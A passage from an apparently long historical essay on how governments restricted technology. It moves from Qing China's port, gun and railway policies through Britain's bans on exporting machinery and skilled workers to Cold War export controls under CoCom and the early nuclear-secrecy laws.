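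According to Nemeth, Schwartz and others who reject the idea of an Ottoman failure do not explain why the Ottomans changed their minds about printing. The nineteenth-century empire still had scribes, a sultan and conservative scholars, and its presses worked much as Gutenberg's had. Muslim printing nevertheless grew from 33 books in the entire eighteenth century to 278 in the decade after 1831. Better type could explain some of this growth, and so could lithography, which reproduces handwriting from a drawing on stone. The first officially approved Ottoman Koran, in 1874, was a lithograph. But the government also lifted the exclusion of Islamic subjects from printing in 1802, and after 1831 it needed school textbooks and an official newspaper.

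Fear for the sultan's authority probably explains why Müteferrika could not print certain works better than it explains why he had no predecessor. Poor type and weak demand seem enough to explain much of the delay, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, given Roman's letter and the refusals that Marsigli and Petrasch reported.

### China's closed coast and its single port

The Qing dynasty has a similar reputation for shutting out foreign inventions, based largely on its control of the coast. From 1661 the government forced people in the south-east to move inland, often by ten miles or more, and soldiers destroyed the villages they left. The government was targeting Zheng Chenggong, a commander loyal to the previous Ming dynasty, whose fleet depended on coastal trade and who took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662. The Qing began to relax the evacuation in 1669, conquered Taiwan in 1683 and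 opened the coast to private trade a year later. Fear of losing power explains these restrictions almost completely, but the threat was an enemy fleet rather than new technology.

In 1757 the Qianlong emperor confined European merchants to one port, Canton. They could deal only with licensed Chinese firms, could live in Canton only during the trading season and could not travel further inland. Chinese people who taught them the language or helped them petition the court ran serious risks. When the English trader James Flint took a complaint north in 1759, the authorities imprisoned him and executed a Chinese man who had helped him write it. The system lasted until Britain forced China to open more ports in 1842, after the first Opium War.

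These rules restricted contact between people far more than they restricted machines. Trade at Canton grew enormously, and the emperors collected European clocks and employed Jesuit astronomers and painters. The court had a strong security motive, since a single port was easier to watch, but it also wanted to protect its customs revenue at Canton. The rules harmed Chinese technology indirectly, by keeping Chinese craftsmen from meeting foreign engineers and reading foreign books.

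In 1793 Qianlong wrote to George III that China had no need of British manufactures, and the letter did much to create the picture of a complacent China. In *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III*, Harrison (2017) argues that the letter became famous as a sign of complacency only in the early twentieth century. Qianlong had taken the British seriously enough to order coastal defences to prepare for trouble. As with Thevet's decree, later readers relied on a short text that suited them and overlooked a more complicated record.

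### Good guns for a few

The Qing dynasty came from Manchuria and ruled a Chinese population many times larger than its own people. Its emperors relied on the banners, hereditary forces of Manchus, Mongols and some Chinese families, and on a larger army of Chinese soldiers, the Green Standard. In the 1670s, during a revolt by three Chinese generals, the Kangxi emperor had the Jesuit Ferdinand Verbiest cast the cannon mentioned above. In 1715 he turned down a provincial commander in Shanxi who offered to make 22 breech-loading guns at his own expense. He replied that those guns belonged to the banners and that the provinces must not make them. Qing law also restricted private ownership of firearms, though people who needed a musket for hunting or defence could sometimes register one.

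The political explanation fits this case closely. The emperor knew the weapon was good, already had it, and kept it from an army that might one day turn on him. This is also one of the few Qing cases in which the ruler had better technology than the people he excluded, so his refusal resembles denying technology to a rival, although the army was his own.

Andrade (2016), in *The Gunpowder Age*, attributes China's military weakness in the nineteenth century mainly to peace rather than to such limits. Chinese armies had copied and improved European guns when they were fighting hard wars under the Ming and early Qing. After the Qing destroyed their last great rival on the steppe in the 1750s, they faced few dangerous enemies for some 80 years, so, he argues, their armies had little need to improve. European states were meanwhile fighting one another repeatedly and applying new science to gunnery.

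Prohibition explains the timing less well than peace does, because the limits on guns were already in place when Chinese armies could still match their opponents. But the two worked together, because a ruler with no serious foreign enemy can safely keep his provincial armies badly armed, unlike the threatened ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

The policy changed when the threat returned. Britain and France defeated China between 1839 and 1860, and the Taiping rebellion of 1850–1864 almost brought the dynasty down. Provincial officials then built modern arsenals with the court's approval, including the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai in 1865 and the Fuzhou Navy Yard in 1866. Jiangnan made rifles, cannon and steamships, and its translators published Western works on science and engineering. But the early emperors had reason to worry. In October 1911, soldiers of a modern army at Wuchang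 began the uprising that ended the dynasty.

### Censorship and the supply of educated people

Qing emperors also punished writers for words they read as insults to the dynasty or nostalgia for the Ming. Historians call these prosecutions, which ran from the 1660s to the 1780s, the literary inquisition. A single book could lead to the deaths of its author, his relatives and his printers. In the 1770s and 1780s, while assembling a huge imperial library, Qianlong's officials also searched for hostile works and destroyed more than 2,000 titles.

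In *The Literary Inquisition*, Koyama and Xue (2015) measured the effect of the persecutions on education. They compared prefectures that had a persecution with similar prefectures that did not, before and after. Fewer candidates for the civil service examinations came from the affected prefectures afterwards. Using the ages of people in the 1982 census, they also estimated that literacy in those prefectures was about two to four percentage points lower in the early twentieth century, long after the last case.

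The matching is needed because officials found most offending scholars in places that already had many scholars. It cannot remove every difference between the prefectures, and wars and migration during the gap of more than a century could also have affected the results. The estimates measure schooling, not invention. If frightened families invested less in learning, engineering probably suffered along with poetry, but nobody has measured that.

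Qing censors may have harmed technical books by accident. Song Yingxing's illustrated handbook of Chinese crafts, from 1637, had become so rare in China that publishers in the 1920s reprinted it from a Japanese edition. Some writers blame the Qing inquisition, which hunted for disloyal books. Yet an imperial encyclopaedia of the 1720s had copied much of the handbook, which suggests that the court did not object to the techniques. Fear of losing power explains the inquisition at least as well as it explains any other Qing policy, but the emperors did not fear printing or engineering.

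### A railway bought to be torn up

The Woosung railway is the clearest case of the Qing government removing a working technology. The British firm Jardine Matheson and its partners had bought land between Shanghai and the port of Woosung on the understanding that they would build a road. Instead they built a railway about nine miles long and opened it in 1876 without the government's consent. That August a train killed a man on the track. In October the government agreed to buy the line for 285,000 taels of silver, and let the company run it for another year while the government paid. In 1877 Shen Baozhen, the governor-general at Nanjing, had the railway taken up.

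Shen is unlikely to have opposed the railway out of hostility to machinery, because he had run the Fuzhou Navy Yard, where Chinese workers were building steamships under French engineers. He and his colleagues objected that foreigners had built the line on Chinese soil by a trick, and they feared that foreign troops could use it. The rails went to Taiwan, where another official wanted a railway but could not pay for one. The government also paid full price for the line before destroying it, which shows that it was asserting its right to decide, and doing so legally.

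Still, sovereignty explains why the Qing took over this railway, but not why they failed to run it or build others. Officials also worried about carters and boatmen who would lose work, and about graves in the path of the track. China's next railway, a short line for a coal mine, opened in 1881. By the mid-1890s the country had only a few hundred kilometres of track, while Japan, which had opened its first line in 1872, had more than 3,000. The court changed its mind after Japan defeated China in 1895, as the tsar had after Russia's defeat in the Crimea.

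The Qing feared losing control to foreigners at least as much as they feared their own subjects, which the domestic version of the political replacement effect doesn't account for. Acemoglu and Robinson treat a foreign threat as a reason to adopt technology. At Woosung, the threat was a reason to reject the railway, because foreigners owned it and could have used it against the government. The threat led officials to favour technologies they could control, such as arsenals, over those they could not.

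### Robert Fortune and the tea growers

The Qing came closest to keeping a technology from foreigners with tea, where China did lead. Europeans bought tea at Canton and knew little about how the Chinese grew and processed it. They could not legally visit the inland districts to find out, even after the treaty of 1842 opened more ports. In 1848 the East India Company, which governed much of India, hired the Scottish plant collector Robert Fortune to get the best tea plants and recruit people to work with them.

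Fortune travelled in Chinese dress, with a shaved head and a false pigtail, and claimed to be from a distant province. He visited the green-tea country of Anhui and the black-tea hills of Fujian, and confirmed that the two teas came from the same plant and differed only in how workers processed the leaves. He shipped the plants in sealed glass cases that kept them alive at sea. In *A Journey to the Tea Countries of China* (1852), he reported delivering more than 20,000 plants and eight skilled workers, with their tools, to the Himalayas.

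British agents had brought tea seeds and Chinese tea makers to India in the 1830s. By 1839, nearly a decade before Fortune set out, planters in Assam were selling tea from a native plant in London. Most Indian tea came to depend on that plant, though Fortune's Chinese varieties did better in the cooler hills, especially around Darjeeling. The popular story that one spy created the Indian tea industry by stealing a closely guarded secret is therefore wrong in several ways.

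The barrier still seems to have delayed the Europeans. The general rule that kept foreigners out of the interior protected China's lead more than any law about tea did, and nobody could learn how to make tea by studying the dried leaves. The emperors kept foreigners out because they feared losing power and wanted to watch them. Protecting the tea trade was at most a useful side effect. Qing law also forbade subjects to go abroad without permission, yet eight workers left with Fortune for better pay. By about 1890 Britain was buying more tea from India than from China.

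## Why could Britain not keep its machines and skilled workers at home?

The tea workers who left China with Robert Fortune broke a law against going abroad without permission. Britain had repealed a similar law only in 1824, after trying for a century to stop skilled workers from taking their trades to foreign countries. Until 1843 it also restricted the export of the machines they built and used. Britain was well ahead of its rivals in these machines, and it relied on courts, customs officers and consuls to stay ahead.

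### A century of prohibitions

In 1719 Parliament's main worry was that foreign employers would lure away metalworkers and watchmakers. After the middle of the century foreigners wanted textile machinery most, and Parliament extended the laws to cover it. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major acts between 1695 and 1799, and these were the main steps:

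| Year | What the act forbade | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1695 | Exporting stocking frames | £40 and loss of the frames |
| 1719 | Recruiting craftsmen for foreign employers | Up to £100 and three months in prison |
| 1749 | The same, now for workers in any manufacture; exporting tools for wool or silk | £500 per worker and a year in prison; £200 for tools |
| 1774 | Exporting tools for cotton or linen | £200, and £200 for a captain who knowingly carried them |
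| 1781 | Exporting textile machines, or models and plans of them | £200 and a year in prison |
| 1785–86 | Exporting many tools for iron, steel, glass, pottery, paper and leather | £200 and a year in prison |
| 1799 | Recruiting coal miners | As for other workers |

A worker who had already left could lose more than the person who recruited him. If a British diplomat warned him to come home and he did not return within six months, he forfeited his property in Britain, lost the right to inherit there and became an alien.

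Parliament had good reason to punish recruiters more heavily than exporters of tools. Garmon explains in *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures* that mechanics often built textile machines from experience, without drawings, and that investors and officials only partly understood the machines. A foreigner who wanted a working mill therefore looked for someone who had already built one.

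John Holker spent several decades recruiting experienced workmen for France. He was a Catholic from near Manchester who had supported the Stuart claim to the British throne, and he worked for the French director of commerce, Daniel-Charles Trudaine, and then for Trudaine's son. He also collected English tools, minerals and samples of goods. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, a history from a network of European industrial museums, describes several of Parliament's acts as a response to this activity.

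French recruiters were still at work seventy years later. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents visited English workshops, probably at mealtimes or closing time, and offered high wages. Once the workers were in France, their employers used contracts, debts and a passport system to stop them leaving. Some employers sent recruits back to England to get the latest machines and hire more men.

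### Why enforcement failed

Jeremy credits Board of Trade officials with great ingenuity, but they worked within a poor system. According to Garmon, who draws on Jeremy's research, six government departments shared the job and disagreed about who counted as an artisan, a manufacturer or a mechanic. Smugglers took machines apart and labelled the pieces as farm equipment. Customs officers had trouble recognising banned machines, and often found loose parts in bales of raw cotton.

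Machines could also leave Britain through Ireland, which had its own parliament until 1801. The Irish act of 1785 set a £200 fine for exporting tools used in linen, wool and silk. According to Jeremy's summary, it punished anyone who recruited cotton workers but did not mention cotton tools. Exporters could ship a machine to Ireland and send it on to America. Workers also left this way. Between 1783 and 1812 more than 100,000 people, many of them skilled in textiles, left Ulster for the United States.

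Emigrants also sailed from Britain under false names, carrying only their apprenticeship papers to show an employer. From 1795 foreign ships had to give a port officer a list of passengers with each passenger's occupation. Officers at first enforced this rule so strictly that few foreign ships could leave, which a trading country could hardly tolerate for long. The government also considered a passport system.

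Samuel Mearbeck got his cutlery tools to Boston in about 1817. The American customs officers asked how he had managed to leave England without swearing a false oath. He replied with the poet Samuel Butler's line that the man who imposes an oath makes it, not the man who takes it for convenience. They laughed and had him repeat it so they could write it down.

Britain could do little once people and machines had left. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's article, mentions one energetic consul in Philadelphia who carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them. British diplomats elsewhere rarely identified offenders. *Policing the Ports* (2018) cites the historian Patrick O'Brien's view that the customs service more generally faced sophisticated smuggling gangs and had officers who were easy to bribe.

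Exporters could insure banned machines against seizure. Babbage reports evidence from Galloway, a machine-maker, that the premium was 30 to 40% of the machinery's value, and less for large quantities. Smuggling French watches, lace or silk into England cost about 10%, including transport. Insurers' premiums had to cover their losses, so officers were probably seizing fewer than four in ten shipments. For a foreign buyer, the ban worked like a tax of about a third. But Galloway stood to gain from repeal of the ban, so the true premium may have been higher.

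### Free to leave, but not with a machine

In 1824 a committee under the radical MP Joseph Hume examined the laws on emigration, trade unions and machinery, and Parliament ended the emigration ban that year. Travel to the Continent had resumed after the Napoleonic Wars, and Babbage writes that officials could not see through the disguises workmen used to leave. He adds that the law mostly frightened those who had already left into staying abroad, since they faced punishment if they returned.

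Parliament kept the controls on machinery, but from 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports. A mechanic could now legally move to France and build a loom there that he could not legally export from Britain. Babbage argued that once licences let some machines leave lawfully, nobody could prevent exporters from smuggling out the forbidden ones. English firms could also export machine tools, which foreigners could use to make the textile machines that Britain would not sell them.

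British policy therefore fell behind the technology. In the eighteenth century the government was right to concentrate on keeping craftsmen at home, even though they were hard to police. By the 1830s it was letting precision tools leave the country that could do some of the craftsmen's work.

### Mill owners against machine-makers

Many of Manchester's cotton masters campaigned for free trade in grain, which would have held down their wage bills. They still defended the ban on exporting machinery, since cheaper machines would have lowered their foreign rivals' costs.

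The machine-makers, who wanted to export, were gaining influence. *The West Yorkshire Textile Engineering Industry, 1780-1850* (Cookson, 1994) shows that textile engineering in Yorkshire grew from almost nothing in the late eighteenth century into a major industry by 1850. This growth gave the campaign to repeal the export ban more supporters, but it also weakens the claim that the ban crippled the makers, since they did well for decades while it was in force.

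In 1832 Babbage gave the fullest argument for repeal. He imagined two manufacturers, one in a rich country with good machines and one in a poor country with bad ones. The first improves his machines and cuts his price. The second initially knows only that the price has fallen, so he works harder and spends less. When that fails, he studies his rival's cloth, writes letters, travels to the rich country and questions workmen, some of whom deceive him. At best he goes home with good drawings, and then has to build the machines with worse tools and at greater cost. By then two or three years have passed, and the first manufacturer has recovered most of his outlay and can cut his price again.

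By this argument, a leader's head start protects him without any law, as long as he keeps improving. Babbage thought machine-makers would serve their own country first because home customers were easier to reach and to trust. London makers already charged foreigners 5 to 25% more, partly because they had to send one of their best workmen to set up a complicated machine, and he might stay abroad. Selling old machines to foreigners would also help British mills pay for new ones. A larger machine-making industry would employ more highly skilled and better-paid workers, who could get through a slump more easily than mill hands.

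He also relied on evidence that machines alone would not make foreigners competitive. One witness told a parliamentary committee that a cotton manufacturer who had left Manchester seven years earlier and had not kept up would lose his business to those who had stayed. Many witnesses thought that Britain would keep its superiority "for ages".

The witnesses were too confident. Japanese cotton mills trained workers with translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a Lancashire machine-maker. By 1910 Japan's spinning mills produced 96% as much per unit of capital as Britain's, and its weaving mills produced 98% as much. In the 1930s Japan overtook Britain as an exporter of cotton cloth. The mill owners' fear came true about ninety years after repeal. Keeping the ban would probably not have saved them, because by then other countries also sold textile machinery.

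Home demand for machinery weakened in the slump that began in the late 1830s, which made foreign orders more attractive. A new committee took evidence in 1841, and Parliament repealed the remaining controls in August 1843.

### Machines without mechanics

Someone in England sent a spinning mule, a machine for making fine yarn, to Philadelphia in 1783, only a few years after Samuel Crompton invented the mule. It came without a mechanic who knew the machine. Joseph Hague tried to assemble it and failed, although he had built the city's first known spinning jenny, a simpler, hand-powered machine, in 1774–75.

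Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a partner of Richard Arkwright, who had patented the water frame, a water-powered spinning machine. In his 1973 article, Jeremy notes that Slater decided to emigrate after he read in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had given John Hague a reward (£100) and was supporting a society to promote manufactures. He sailed in 1789, landed in New York and went to Rhode Island instead of Philadelphia. A Rhode Island merchant, Moses Brown, had bought spinning machines that nobody could run profitably. Slater had brought no machine with him, but he rebuilt Brown's machinery from memory with local craftsmen, and it was spinning yarn by the end of 1790.

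Henry Wansey, a Wiltshire clothier who visited a New York cotton mill in 1794, found twelve or fourteen Manchester workmen there using a type of shuttle that he had only recently adopted himself. The mill had built its machines on site from British models. Wansey thought the cloth much inferior to British cloth, though as a competitor he had reason to say so. Skilled immigrants did not guarantee success. The Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures, which Alexander Hamilton promoted, copied British methods without adapting them to a country of farmers, managed its business badly and gave up its factory in 1796.

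Jeremy concludes that a new system of machinery needed an informed mechanic when it first arrived, but that later improvements could travel as models, drawings or books. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, fits this pattern. He took the design of the power loom out of Britain in 1810–11 and needed a skilled mechanic, Paul Moody, to help him build one. By then New England had been running spinning mills for twenty years and had skilled mechanics.

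British emigrants founded a machine-building industry in Belgium. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building textile machinery at Verviers in 1799. In 1817 his son John opened an engineering works at Seraing, which became one of the largest in Europe and produced steam engines, ironwork and locomotives. John reportedly boasted that he had new English inventions at Seraing within ten days of their appearance. His firm could sell machines across the Continent, while British competitors had to apply for export licences.

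British experts disagreed about whether foreigners could copy a machine from drawings alone, and their views matched their interests. In the 1820s London engineers, led by Henry Maudslay, told Parliament that the French could copy the new machines from pictures in encyclopaedias, which implied that the export ban was useless. Textile manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk replied that even a model was not enough and foreigners would need a full-sized machine, which supported keeping the ban. William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, said that the French had obtained English machines but "failed in setting them to work". Jeremy thinks that experience explains some of the disagreement. Maudslay had pioneered precision metal-cutting tools and probably overestimated what foreigners could do without them.

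### Who could read the instructions?

By the 1830s anyone who read English could learn about cotton machinery from encyclopaedias and spinning manuals. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, ask whether countries caught up only when people could read such material in their own language. They searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

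They then estimated how much each industry stood to gain from British inventions by comparing the wording of 460 English manuals, mostly from the mid-nineteenth century, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The more closely an industry's manuals matched the patents, the higher its score. Textile yarn scored about 0.15 and lead under 0.01. Finally, they compared these scores with export growth between 1880 and 1910 in up to 93 industries and 37 countries and colonies.

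In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry whose score was one standard deviation higher. The higher-scoring industry's exports grew about 7 points slower in regions that spoke none of the four main technical languages, and less than 1 point faster in regions that spoke one of them. Outside Japan, then, access to technical books seems to have kept countries from losing ground in modern industries more than it produced a boom.

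Japan had few technical books in 1870 and at first lacked words for much of what they described. When a Japanese lord wanted to read an English book on cotton spinning, his adviser needed a year to have it translated into Dutch, a language he knew. The government sponsored English–Japanese dictionaries, the first in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. At least 74% of translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the state. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that competitors could paraphrase. Between 1880 and 1890, the number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 to 2,823. An industry's score became positively related to its export growth only after this increase.

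The timing is good evidence that books mattered, but Japan also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, sent students abroad and made schooling compulsory. Juhász and colleagues point out that many of these reforms were in place by 1875, well before manufactured exports took off. But children who entered school in the 1870s reached the workforce in the 1880s, so education could have produced a similar delay. The finding also depends heavily on a single country, though it is hard to see how mill managers could have used British methods widely without reading about them.

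The Japanese relied on people as well as books. One official who bought foreign equipment advised bringing home "a live machine", meaning an instructor, along with the dead one. For countries far from Europe, language was probably a higher barrier than Parliament's laws, and it lasted longer.

### What did the ban achieve?

Nobody has a good estimate of how long the British ban delayed other countries, and the dates when machines arrived abroad are a poor guide. Philadelphia had a jenny about five years after James Hargreaves patented it in 1770, while Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, did not work well in America until Slater rebuilt it in 1790. The laws covered both machines from 1774, so the difference was probably due more to the War of Independence and to how hard the water frame was to build and run than to customs enforcement.

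France might seem a better test, because its government was trying hard to catch up. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) doubts the suggestion that the ban on exporting machines helped keep French cotton spinning behind Britain's, because the ban leaked and because New England, which faced the same ban, had an arguably more advanced industry. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* finds that during the Napoleonic Wars, mechanised spinning grew faster in the parts of the French Empire that were better protected from trade with Britain. The ban was in force throughout, so competition from British yarn seems to have held back at least some French spinners who could otherwise have mechanised.

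*Technology adoption and productivity growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) uses records of individual French cotton mills to show that even in mills that had the machines, productivity was low at first and varied widely, because owners had to learn by trial and error how to organise a factory. A law against exporting machines could not have caused that delay.

The ban may have encouraged foreign machine-makers. A premium of 30 to 40% on smuggled machines protected anyone abroad who could build a tolerable copy for less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* (2025) argues that American machines sold overseas partly because the better British ones were illegal or hard to buy, and that American makers then improved by producing on a large scale. The essay gives no figures, but Cockerill's works in Belgium fit the argument. Pennsylvania briefly banned machine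 exports from 1788, but exempted the cards used to comb wool and cotton because Philadelphia already made enough to supply the whole continent.

The failure of the Philadelphia mule and the price of smuggling suggest that the ban caused some delay. It probably added a few years for complicated machines before about 1800, when few foreigners could copy them and few mechanics had emigrated. By the 1820s it cannot have added much. Historians could test this with the Board of Trade's licence applications from 1825 to 1843. Jeremy collected from them each machine's destination, the fibre it processed and the stage of production it served. If machines the Board refused to license reached foreign mills no later than the ones it approved, the ban had stopped working well before Parliament repealed it.

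## What did Cold War export controls achieve?

Britain guarded its machinery alone because for decades few other countries could make it. After 1945 the United States led in more fields than Britain ever had, but it needed help from West Germany, France, Britain and later Japan, which could supply much of what it wanted to withhold. American governments tried to keep industrial technology from the Soviet bloc, nuclear technology from almost everyone, strong encryption from foreigners in general and, after the Cold War, satellites from China.

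### CoCom and its vetoes

In November 1949 the United States and its main allies agreed to coordinate their restrictions on trade with communist countries. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 and eventually had seventeen members, including Japan and most of NATO. It had no founding treaty and perhaps no written agreement. Several governments would have struggled to defend it in their parliaments, so they preferred not to discuss it in public.

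The members kept one list of weapons, one of nuclear items and one of industrial goods that might have a military use, such as computers and machine tools. They seldom argued about the first two. They divided the industrial list into goods they would not sell, goods they would sell in limited quantities, and goods they would sell if they could monitor how the buyer used them. The industrial list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 during the Korean War and was down to 118 by 1958.

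A company that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to request an exception, which every member of CoCom, the Paris committee that coordinated the controls, had to approve. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that members approved nearly all requests. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and refused 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Governments often settled awkward cases privately instead of bringing them to the committee, so these figures do not show how many sales the veto power prevented.

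The United States was the strictest member of CoCom, but it also asked for the most exceptions. American companies accounted for about half of the exceptions approved between 1971 and 1975, largely because they led in computers.

At first the United States could use aid to put pressure on its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe came to $1.8 billion. The U.S. Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold banned goods to the communist bloc. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and the United States never carried out the threat. From then on the allies cooperated only as far as they thought the controls served their own interests.

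### Quarrels with allies

In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. A French firm got the contract instead, so the Soviet Union still got a computer. Carter reversed his decision the following April.

French officials complained that members used CoCom against commercial rivals by objecting to another country's sale until their own companies could make the same product. They also resented the American rule that a foreign buyer needed Washington's permission to resell American equipment. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, no other member had such a rule.

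The allies' worst quarrel was over a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States banned sales of pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union. In 1982 it extended the ban to foreign companies that used American technology. European governments told their firms to ignore the ban and honour their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The United States lifted the sanctions that November. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of what CoCom implies for controls on China, concludes that the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union.

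### Eight milling machines

CoCom banned the sale of milling machines that could cut along more than two axes at once, because they can shape smooth submarine propellers, which make less noise. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell four nine-axis machines to a Soviet trading organisation for about $17 million. It told the Japanese trade ministry that they were two-axis machines for a civilian site in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and labelled some of them spare parts. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines disguised as drills, and all eight machines went to Leningrad.

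The Japanese officials depended on the exporter's description, like the British customs officers who could not recognise a dismantled loom. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the small trading firm that had introduced the parties reported it to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

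Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers down until it learned that French firms were selling them similar machines. Each exporter had less reason to obey once it suspected others were cheating, and the penalties were too small to change that. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine about $15,700. The Japanese government also barred it from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it perhaps $100 million in sales, but the ban came only after the Soviets had the machines.

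Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. One widely quoted figure, $30 billion, was based on a claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that American officials contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. A Norwegian police report, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984. Congress therefore probably overestimated the harm done by the eight Japanese machines and considerably underestimated how much technology got past CoCom's controls.

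### How far behind did CoCom keep the Soviet Union?

Official estimates of the American lead over the Soviet Union in electronics differ. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, wrote that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later used documents leaked from inside the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, to calculate that Soviet spying and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Yet in 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the Soviet chip industry eight to nine years behind. Mountain had an interest in showing that controls worked, while officials who wanted tighter controls stood to gain from showing how much technology the Soviets were still getting.

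None of these figures measures the effect of the controls. If the Soviet Union was five years behind with CoCom, it might still have been four years behind without it. In its 1986 report, the CIA judged that export controls were only "possibly" a cause of the gap and mostly blamed Soviet management, as Merton points out in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

Refusing to sell technology to a country changes little if the country cannot use what it buys. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new machine could make them miss those quotas. Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three turns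 anticlockwise. In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) reviewed the research and found no substantial evidence that American policy had held Soviet technology back.

East Germany's experience weakens this argument, because its planned economy could evidently use some foreign knowledge. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used reports that East German informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989 to compare productivity in the industries they covered. It estimates that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. If East Germany was half as productive as West Germany, for example, it would have been only about 43% as productive without its spies. Barriers to foreign knowledge therefore probably held it back somewhat. But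 spies also took company secrets that nobody would have sold with or without CoCom, so the estimate does not measure what the controls achieved.

Soviet behaviour supports the same conclusion. Around 1980 the KGB had about a thousand officers collecting foreign technology, and Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the controls worked is how hard Soviet diplomats lobbied against them. In *Minding the Gap*, a history of the computer embargo, Cappiello argues that changes in Western controls led to changes in Soviet policy, and that together these widened the computing gap far more than anyone expected. Soviet planners chose to copy Western computers and chips, and by the time their engineers could reproduce a Western factory, the West had newer technology. The embargo may have encouraged that choice, although copying also looked cheaper than inventing.

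The Soviet armed forces got the best engineers and materials first, and absorbed technology better than civilian industry did. Philip Hanson, the leading historian of this trade, judged in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on them. A delay of a few years in military electronics seems plausible, though no one has shown it. Such a delay would have cost the embargo's members little, because trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than about a tenth of their total trade. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* gives the controls more credit, but notes that they were easier to enforce because the bloc had largely cut itself off from Western markets.

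CoCom's members closed it in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two years later they, Russia and other states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 participating states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of international security agreements, describes how these states agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, and tell one another about sales and refusals. Each state decides for itself what to license, so a single member can't stop another's sale as it could in CoCom. A single member can still block a new control, and Russia has obstructed updates to the lists since its relations with the West broke down.

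### Cutting off Britain

Britain and Canada had worked with the United States on the wartime atomic bomb. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. According to the UK Defence Journal, it ended American nuclear cooperation with all other countries, including allies, from January 1947. Anyone who passed on restricted atomic information risked the death penalty.

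The American monopoly lasted until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Soviet spies inside the wartime project had passed on its secrets before the act existed. Britain tested its own bomb off the Australian coast on 3 October 1952. Some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, and the act could not remove the skills they had brought home.

The act left Britain to build a bomb alone or go without, and the government chose to build one because it badly wanted to be a major power. Britain, an American ally, therefore spent scarce money repeating American work. Its first atomic test did not persuade Congress to share again, because the United States was about to test a hydrogen bomb. One congressman said an exchange would be "trading a horse for a rabbit". Britain exploded a successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, which gave it something to trade.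 The next year Congress amended the act and cooperation resumed.

### Denial with promised help

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 barred members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and required those members to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear sites. In return, the treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as power reactors.

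India did not sign, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The reactor needed heavy water to run, which came from the United States. When the Canadian foreign minister discussed the test with Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, Kissinger said the American safeguards were "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. He chose a small, discreet meeting of the main suppliers over a large public conference.

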